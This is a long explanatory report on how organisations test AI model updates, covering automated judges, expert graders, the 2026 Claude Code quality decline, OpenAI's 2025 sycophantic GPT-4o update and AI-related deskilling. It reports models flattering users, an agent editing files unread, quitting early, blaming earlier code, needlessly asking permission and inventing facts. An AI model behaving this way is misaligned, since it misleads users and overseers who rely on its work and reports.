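None of these methods shows whether the model improved. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the question as whether the model's current weights are the same as its original weights. The test doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct. The insurer's letters may have become longer because they now explain decisions properly, or because they now ramble.

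Change detection is still useful as an alarm. The insurer could run a cheap test every day and call in its assessors only when something seems to have changed. But the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the decisions are still right, because a change that makes 3% of them wrong could leave the length and tone of the letters unchanged.

### Automated judges

An automated judge is an AI model that grades another model's outputs. It can mark thousands of answers, and could replace 1,180 hours of assessors' time if its marks match theirs closely enough.

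Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. If the insurer's judge approved every decision by the new version, it would agree with the assessors 93% of the time and never find an error. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each mark. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the judge that approves everything, both pₒ and pₑ are 0.93, so kappa is 0.

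The best AI judges can match experts in some professional work. In *PRBench* (2025), AI judges and human experts graded answers to 101 professional tasks. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The judges o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. All of them marked whether an answer met each item on a detailed list of criteria, which is easier than deciding what a good answer should contain.

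*SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, also reports encouraging results. One security expert scored 60 checkpoints, and the judges' scores were within one point of the expert's for 98% of them. No judge noticeably favoured models from its own family.

Judges vary widely, though. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them and collected about 541,000 judgments. On a benchmark of human preferences between two answers, raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of this gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figures exclude. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the first benchmark and 20th on the second, so a judge's success on one kind of work is weak evidence of how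 it would do on another.

Some judges also choose an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. Its repeated judgments were also highly consistent, so a customer who checked only for consistency would have thought it reliable. An organisation can reduce this bias by presenting every pair in both orders. Judges used to favour longer answers as well, but the study found almost no sign of this in any of the 21 judges.

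A judge's mistakes can also hide a real difference between versions. Casey and colleagues compared their best automatic judge with their human assessors. On Verint's own questions, the judge accepted about 90% of right answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. On the public questions, it accepted only about 10% of wrong answers, so testing it on the public set alone would have made it look far more dependable than it was on Verint's work. These estimates are rough because the sample was small.

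If the insurer's judge had the same error rates as on Verint's questions, it would pass about 85.2% of the old version's decisions (0.905 × 90% + 0.375 × 10%) and 86.8% of the new version's. The true gain of three points would appear as 1.6 points, and the insurer would need several times as many claims to be confident it was real. The insurer could correct the estimate, as Casey and colleagues did, if it knew the judge's error rates, but it can learn those only by having people mark a sample.

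### When the judge changes too

The judge is also a model that a provider can update or retire. As with the AI models that marked school essays, newer judges aren't consistently stricter or more lenient, and they aren't always better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient throughout. The new Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each.

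When the researchers used Mistral's scores to select the best 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed with the update. Much of this was noise, since scoring the proposals twice with the same version also changed the selection. The update added 14 percentage points to the share that changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges from two model families on four sets of cases. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, only moving from the smallest model to the next size up reliably improved accuracy.

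A change of judge can easily look like a change in the model it grades. In Zhang and Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 judged much more strictly than GPT-5.4. If the insurer had GPT-5.4 mark its old version in spring and GPT-5.5 mark the new one in autumn, the new version could look worse even if it made the same decisions. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the old version's answers and having one judge mark both sets at the same time.

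Before adopting a new judge, an organisation can have it score a small set of cases that experts have already assessed for quality. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls to the judge on 48 cases. If the judge gives nearly every case the same score, the organisation shouldn't use it. If it ranks the cases differently, the organisation should have it score everything again instead of mixing old and new scores. If it is only stricter or more lenient, correcting its scores may be enough. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the procedure gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

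Even a fixed judge can stop agreeing with people because the cases have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". A judge that the insurer checked on burst pipes in winter may be poor at storm damage in spring. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether the judge or the system it grades has changed. The simplest check is to have the judge mark some old answers again. If the marks shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

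### Where testing is cheap

Testing takes the least work when a computer can check the answers, as it often can with code. An organisation can then run thousands of checks every night, which makes it practical to detect even a one-point difference between versions. But code can pass every test and still be slow or hard to maintain.

Testing is also easy when the correct answer soon becomes known. A shop that uses a model to forecast tomorrow's sales will know the true figure by closing time tomorrow. It can run two versions side by side for a few months and compare their errors without asking an expert to judge the forecasts.

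A short program could test some of the insurer's work, but much of it is harder to test. The program could check in every decision that the payment doesn't exceed the policy limit and that the model has subtracted the excess. It couldn't determine whether a stain on a ceiling came from a burst pipe or from years of slow damage. For that, the insurer needs an assessor or a judge whose marks an assessor has checked.

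Waiting for outcomes wouldn't help much either. Customers who receive too little may complain, but those who receive too much rarely do. If the insurer compared versions by counting complaints, it would tend to prefer the one that overpaid.

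## What does domain expertise add to testing?

To test its model, the insurer needs an assessor who can tell whether a ceiling stain came from a burst pipe. Besides marking the model's answers, she can choose the claims for the test, spot a mistake in a well-written decision, and explain what her colleagues will do with that decision. One person may be good at some of these tasks and poor at others.

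### Four contributions

The most familiar contribution of domain experts is knowing the right answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. One question was how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The model's answer gave a place, a year and the number of faulty microphones. A model developer noted that crucial information was missing. The expert specified that the model had left out the main early test, which had taught the team most about improving the array. The expert also marked the answer as wrong about the order of events. The expert's comment would be far more useful than the developer's to a programmer trying to fix the problem.

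Experts also know which cases matter. An assessor would probably ask the insurer to test slow leaks, empty houses and claims with an earlier payment, because she has seen people get these wrong. A programmer who picked claims at random might get only a handful of them. The insurer still needs a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong, so it should score the assessor's difficult cases separately.

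Noticing errors that fluent text hides is a different skill from knowing the domain. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people grading a model's answers were more satisfied with detailed answers and those with more references, even when the quality was doubtful. Dense information also hid contradictions and factual errors from them. An insurance assessor reading a polished account of a burst pipe may notice old stain rings in the photographs, which suggest a slow leak. But she may also find the account so convincing that she never looks at the photographs, even though she would have decided the claim correctly on her own.

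The insurer's division between unusual and ordinary claims shows why it matters to know how colleagues use the output. Suppose the insurer hires a consultant with thirty years' experience of home insurance to mark its 500 test claims. He marks them all correctly, finds that the new version is right on 93% and the old one on 90%, and recommends the new version. One of the insurer's own assessors objects, because her team rechecks only the unusual claims and wrong decisions on the ordinary ones have risen from 10 to 25. She and the consultant agree about every claim in the test, but he doesn't know which claims her team rechecks.

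### Complaints about Claude Code

In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that every senior engineer on her team had described similar experiences. Her complaint, filed as issue 42796, included an analysis of 6,852 logged sessions.

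The logs record each tool call, such as reading a file, searching the code or making an edit. The programmer benvanik (2026) posted an analysis with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and described the data as his own, so all the sessions may come from one person's projects. Claude wrote the analysis.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
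|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait"), per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Reading matters because a programmer who changes one file without looking at the files around it can easily break something elsewhere. According to benvanik, the model sometimes did subtler damage by putting new code between a comment and the function it explained. Computers ignore comments, so such code can pass every automatic test and still mislead the next person who reads it. The model also began to break the project's written rules about names and layout, which ran to more than 5,000 words.

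He had written a small program that recognised phrases such as "good stopping point" and stopped Claude from giving up early, blaming faults on earlier code or asking needlessly for permission to continue. It intervened 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before that date. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because he added each phrase after an incident in which the model had used it, so the list would naturally match bad sessions best.

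The comparison between periods has weaknesses too. Judging by the percentages, the first period contained only about 1,160 edits, against roughly 14,900 in the third. Most of the January logs were missing because Claude had deleted them. In early March, Laurenzo had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Some of the change in the model's behaviour may therefore reflect a change in its work. But the number of files read for each edit had already fallen by mid-February, before this expansion, and Laurenzo's colleagues had noticed a decline in their own work.

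The analysis attributed the problem to a reduction in the model's reasoning, the text it produces for itself before it acts. Anthropic had begun hiding this text from users in early March, but each hidden passage still carried a signature, a string of characters whose length closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971 across 7,146 passages where both were visible). From the signature lengths, the analysis estimated that typical reasoning had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and 560 in the first days of March. It argued that a model with less room to reason takes shortcuts, such as editing a file without reading it.

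### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to Laurenzo that the new setting only hid the reasoning and didn't reduce it. He pointed to two deliberate changes: a February feature that let the model decide how long to reason, and a lower default effort level. He also explained how users could raise the effort level again.

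Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, lists three changes to the harness. The model's weights did not change, and programmers who used the model through the API weren't affected.

| Dates | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Answers came faster, but users found the model less intelligent |
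| 26 March to 10 April | It began deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made earlier choices |
| 16 to 20 April | It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. In its tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and the company judged the speed worth the loss. It announced the change inside the product and showed users how to reverse it, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off. The tests had measured the loss of capability fairly well, but they couldn't show how much programmers would mind it.

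The bug in the second change got past human reviewers, automated code review and several kinds of software test. Anthropic's staff didn't notice it in their own work either, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it in most of their sessions. After they began looking, they took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and repeated the comparison with a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The 3% measures the effect of one instruction on one test, not the whole decline that users had complained about since March.

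Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It acknowledged in its post-mortem that "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified". The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't describe one consistent fault.

Estimates of the damage depended heavily on what people measured. Nolan quotes Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, as saying his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The same article reports tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. A customer who tested only for vulnerabilities would have seen almost no change. Kennedy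 warned that inexperienced programmers wouldn't notice the defects his team found.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut the model's reasoning to save it. Anthropic says it never deliberately makes its models worse. But the changes had an economic side, since the company wanted faster answers and longer-lasting usage allowances for customers. Less reasoning would achieve both and also save computing power, so users can't infer the company's motive from the changes alone.

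### Where the two accounts differ

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, although the post-mortem doesn't confirm all her claims. The dates match less well than the symptoms. Of the three changes, only the lower effort setting was in force from 8 to 23 March, the worst period in the table. The deletion bug began in the last week of the logs, which end on 1 April, and the instruction about length came two weeks after that date.

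None of the three changes can have caused the earlier part of the decline. The model read 5.2 files for each edit in the week of 9 February and 2.8 in the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort setting.

Hiding the reasoning can't have caused it either, because by the analysis's own estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by two-thirds before Anthropic began hiding it. Anthropic's reply on that point is therefore consistent with Laurenzo's data. Her case doesn't depend on hiding being the cause, because reasoning could have become shorter for some other reason, and hiding it made the change harder for customers to see.

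One possible reason is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that lets the model vary how much it reasons at each turn. Cherny read five transcripts from another user, who had requested high effort in every session. The model hadn't reasoned at all on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning the feature off while his colleagues investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. The post-mortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause, and five transcripts from one user aren't enough to show that it caused the decline in AMD's logs.

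Another user's records suggest that the February decline didn't affect everyone. Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, compared Opus 4.5 with the newly released Opus 4.6 across 2,837 of his own tasks and found that the new model made 44% more tool calls per task. The extra calls weren't necessarily used for reading, but a model that had stopped checking its work would probably not have made more of them. The decline could have depended on session length or code difficulty, or there could have been two separate declines.

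The engineers in this episode drew on their expertise before they measured anything. They noticed that something was wrong while they were working, and they knew what to count because they knew that a careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it. A manager with the same logs but no programming experience might have counted edits and concluded that the tool had become more productive.

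The logs then showed how large the change was and when it began. Users had reported a decline on 8 March, but the logs put its start about three weeks earlier. They made the complaint much harder to dismiss as bad luck and let other people check the proposed explanation against the dates. The engineers could not identify the deletion bug from their logs, because that required access to Anthropic's software. Anthropic says it eventually found the faults thanks to users who reported specific problems or posted examples its staff could reproduce.

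The deletion bug also shows the value of knowing which cases matter. Anthropic described a session resumed after an hour's break as a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported having eleven such sessions open, after recently closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Anyone who worked like Willison would have tested a long break.

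Knowing how colleagues use the output also matters. One user quoted by InfoQ observed that someone working directly with Claude Code can see a drop in quality and correct it. If a company runs the tool automatically, its staff may discover a mistake only several steps later. An update that only inconveniences one team could therefore do serious damage to another.

Laurenzo asked Anthropic to publish the amount of reasoning used for each request, which would let customers monitor it. Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* reports that her team had already moved to a competitor. The team had people who could tell that the tool had got worse, and it had an alternative to switch to.

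### OpenAI's over-flattering update

Experts at a provider may doubt a new version even when the provider's tests show no problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive behaviour and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of training that had limited sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

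The new version generally did well in OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the experienced model designers who had spent time talking to the new version said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these impressions, OpenAI launched the update, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well, and completed the release on 25 April. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, and it has since called the launch "the wrong call".

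OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, although staff had discussed the risk before, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the testers' warning and the lack of a test for sycophancy among the signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely. The testers' unease gave the company a reason to investigate, and a test for sycophancy might then have found the fault.

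OpenAI's account also covers only one launch. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. If they had vague doubts about half of the good updates, blocking every update they doubted would delay many improvements. OpenAI has nevertheless promised to let such judgements block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

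An organisation can often turn a vague doubt into something it can test. If an insurer's assessor thinks the new version's letters "feel wrong", she could underline the passages that bother her in 20 of them. If most of those passages promise payment before anyone has checked the policy, the insurer could search a few hundred letters from each version for such promises. If the passages have nothing in common, the insurer has less reason to delay the update.

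### Expert and lay graders

The users in OpenAI's trial were judging whether they liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares experts and laypeople as judges of emotional support from AI models. Both groups rated responses on qualities the researchers called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The table shows how much they agreed, measured mostly by kappa.

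| Agreement between | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual laypeople | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Laypeople's average and experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The exact gaps are uncertain because the researchers used a different formula for the agreement between individual laypeople, and because the figures involving experts come from only 60 responses. Still, the gaps are large for all three qualities. Averaging laypeople's ratings cancelled out some of the randomness and produced moderate agreement with the experts. An organisation that can't afford experts should get several people to rate each answer instead of trusting one.

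An organisation might do better still with an automated judge than with laypeople. In the same study, two AI judges' agreement with the experts' average score was between 0.63 and 0.72, higher than the laypeople's. The researchers warn that this doesn't show the judges were better than the experts, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of their individual quirks and makes the result easier to match. The researchers also needed those experts to find out which judges were any good.

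Agreement among experts makes their ratings more useful for comparing versions. If two laypeople give very different scores to the same letter, a small difference in scores between an old version and a new one may depend mainly on who read which letters. Experts who agree can still be wrong, since people with the same training can share the same mistake.

Using experts instead of automatic scores can also change which version ranks highest. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a study of systems that answered questions about COVID-19 research. The usual automatic scores favoured a version that human graders disliked, and experts preferred one with lower scores. They also cite a review of studies in which people judged computer-written text, only 28% of which used domain experts. Published claims that one version writes better than another may therefore be weak evidence of how a specialist would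 rate them.

### How much expertise is enough?

The insurer may not need its best assessor for every test. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the person's expertise in that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the model to check, and whether they corrected the model more often than it corrected them. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow.

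A session was a "verified success" if Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Anthropic compared sessions that involved the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and people in similar occupations.

| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
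| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Occupation mattered less, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%. A working knowledge of the subject seems to have been more useful than a background in programming.

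These results measure how well people use a model, which is somewhat different from judging a new version. But both tasks can involve noticing that the model has gone wrong and explaining how. For the insurer, this suggests that assessors with a few years' experience could do much of the marking, leaving the most senior ones to settle the hardest claims.

The study can't prove that expertise caused the success. Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a person whose session is going well may sound more expert. A user's statement that the work succeeded could also count as firm evidence of success, so a novice who approved faulty code might have been counted as a success, in which case the true gap between novices and experts would be larger. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, and it has a commercial interest in showing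 that people outside software can succeed with its product.

Success rates rose over the seven months, for people in software jobs and for everyone else, even though the period includes much of the spring decline. An average across thousands of kinds of work can improve while long, difficult sessions get worse.

### Where experts go wrong

Experts miss errors they don't think to look for. Martin-Boyle and colleagues observed ten scientists assessing answers about their own papers. The scientists noticed wrong or incomplete statements without help. A list of 20 kinds of error, developed by the researchers from 68 earlier answers, seemed to help them find invented details and faulty citations they had overlooked. Ten people are too few to measure how much the list helped, and a second look might have been useful even without it. Still, a list takes little effort to make, and the insurer's assessors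 could write one from mistakes they have already seen.

Experts also disagree, as they did over emotional support and the professional tasks in *PRBench*. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that this disagreement can be informative and that researchers shouldn't treat it simply as an error to remove. It cites research showing that a majority vote can erase important differences between graders. Suppose two of the insurer's assessors accept a customer's word about when a leak began, and a third always asks for a plumber's report. A vote would settle each test claim but hide the fact that staff follow two different rules, so the insurer would be judging the model against a standard it hadn't chosen.

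Experienced users can also mistake chance for decline. Many Claude Code users believed that the tool was worst during American working hours, when demand was presumably high. benvanik tested this with his logs. From 8 March, the estimated length of reasoning was about 18% lower in the evening and at night than during working hours, the opposite of what those users expected. The analysis still kept the theory that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, citing low estimates at 5 pm and 7 pm on the American west coast. Among 24 hourly estimates, some will be low by chance. The highest estimate, at 1 am, came from only 13 passages.

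Christie took more care with this problem when he compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. He tested 529 possible differences, and the 21 that survived the Bonferroni correction are probably real. A user who had noticed any of the other 508 in daily work could have described it persuasively, but the data would have been too weak to support the claim.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) suggests using automated judges to flag cases early for human review, which would save experts' time. It also warns that these judges share the biases and limitations of the models they assess, so experts would still need to read some of the answers the judges pass.

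On some tasks the model may be better than the expert. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares models with experts in reviewing research papers on microbes and cancer. The models' long answers overlapped with the experts' about as much as the experts' overlapped with each other. Asked to find errors in how papers presented their results, GPT-5 found three that the human evaluator had missed, but only one of the four that the human had identified. It missed two faulty Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table.

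The comparison included too few errors to show which reviewer was better, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. But the human and the model made different mistakes, so using both would have found more errors than either alone. The models also tended to name the same limitations in a paper, while the experts named different, complementary ones, so a second expert may add more to a review than a second model. Two of the other models reported errors that didn't exist, which somebody would have had to check.

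While investigating Claude Code, Anthropic's staff found a bug that deleted old reasoning, in a change that human reviewers had approved. Anthropic then gave the change to two models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic chose this case because it knew there was a bug, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise in ordinary use.

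The insurer counts a decision as right if an experienced assessor would have reached it, so it would have trouble recognising a model that was better than its assessors. Suppose the assessors who mark the 500 test claims are mistaken about 20 of them. A model that decided every claim correctly would score 96%, while one that made the same 20 mistakes would score 100%. The insurer can reduce this problem by having a second assessor review the claims where the model and the first assessor disagree. She should see both decisions and the reasons for them, without knowing which came from the model.

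## Does working with AI erode the expertise needed to judge it?

The insurer's assessors learned to judge claims by deciding them, and the model now decides most of them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over from human operators. The operators still had to watch the computer and take control if it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be out of practice when she has to step in. She will also need more skill than usual then, because something has already gone wrong.

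Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people, operators can't check each decision by working it out themselves. They can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Many operators in 1983 had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

People learn to judge work in their field largely by doing it, so if AI does the work, they may gradually become worse at judging it. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) defend the first part of this argument in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, saying that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings, or to prove theorems by reading finished proofs, because skill comes from trying, failing and revising. This is more convincing about producing work than about judging it, since many good restaurant critics couldn't run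 a kitchen. But an insurance assessor judges a settlement mainly by working out what she would have paid, so for her the two skills are hard to separate.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", which is failing to acquire a skill at all. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which a person learns something wrong and mistakes it for competence.

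All of these could happen at the insurer. An assessor who has read only unusual claims for three years may have forgotten what an ordinary slow leak looks like. A graduate who joined last year has never decided an ordinary claim alone, so she has not developed that skill in the first place. She may also have learned a false rule from the model's confident explanations, such as that a large stain always means a burst pipe.

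The insurer can also lose expertise without anybody's skill declining. If it has ten assessors, loses two a year and doesn't replace them, it will have four after three years, and those four will have less time to test a new version.

A recruit who remains a novice may do more harm than an expert who gets slightly worse. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, success rose mostly between the novice and intermediate levels. If judging a model's output follows the same pattern, the insurer could tolerate some loss of skill in its senior assessors, but it couldn't replace them with people who had never learned the work.

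### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors had 27.6 years' experience on average. The centres switched the system on or off according to the date, so the doctors went on doing some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In unaided examinations over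 the following three months, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. (*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a later review, gives the second figure as 22.1%, which doesn't match the published count.)

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. After the system arrived, the doctors found more with it than without it, but no more than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared it with unaided work by doctors already used to its help.

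The patients before and after differed slightly. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose, which should have increased the detection rate. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, so these differences probably don't explain the fall, but others might. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study lacks data on why 37% of the patients needed a colonoscopy and on how long doctors spent looking. The rate also fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest, which could partly be chance, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

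Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that detection of advanced adenomas didn't decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it appears, because doctors found so few advanced adenomas, about six per 100 examinations, that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half. Advanced adenomas also tend to be larger, and a less careful doctor would probably miss small growths first.

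Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the system was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them. Responding to another objection, they say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months, which is also a reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. As with GPT-4 in 2023, a change in behaviour can look like a loss of capability. Patients' adenomas are missed in either case, but a hospital could probably correct a lapse in attention faster than it could retrain someone.

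In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing every part of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

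*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since examined the same question. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

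| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group after adjusting for differences between patients. Before that adjustment, the inexperienced doctors seemed to have kept some of the gain. However, their patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which such polyps were less common.

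This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a moderate decline remains possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor would be most likely to miss. And because every doctor used AI, the trial can't show whether the inexperienced ones would have improved more without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites a separate study by Okumura and colleagues as further reassurance.

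### Learning with AI

Experiments with learners point more consistently towards harm, although most have been very short. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned programmers to learn a new tool with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior and had up to 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, a library of Python code they didn't know. They then took a quiz without AI.

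The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults in code. The group without AI had made more mistakes during the task, and the researchers think fixing these helped the programmers learn. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Four who handed over the whole task averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better programmers may have preferred to write their own code.

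The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when AI does a task for them, but questions whether they learn less overall. If AI lets someone finish more tasks, she gets more chances to learn. If she learned 75% as much from each task, she would have to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The AI group in the experiment fell well short of that, taking about 23 minutes on average instead of 25. However, Goedecke points out that half of them spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and that the others were 25% faster than the group without AI. The assistant also used GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time.

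Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 and some alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped almost twice as many.

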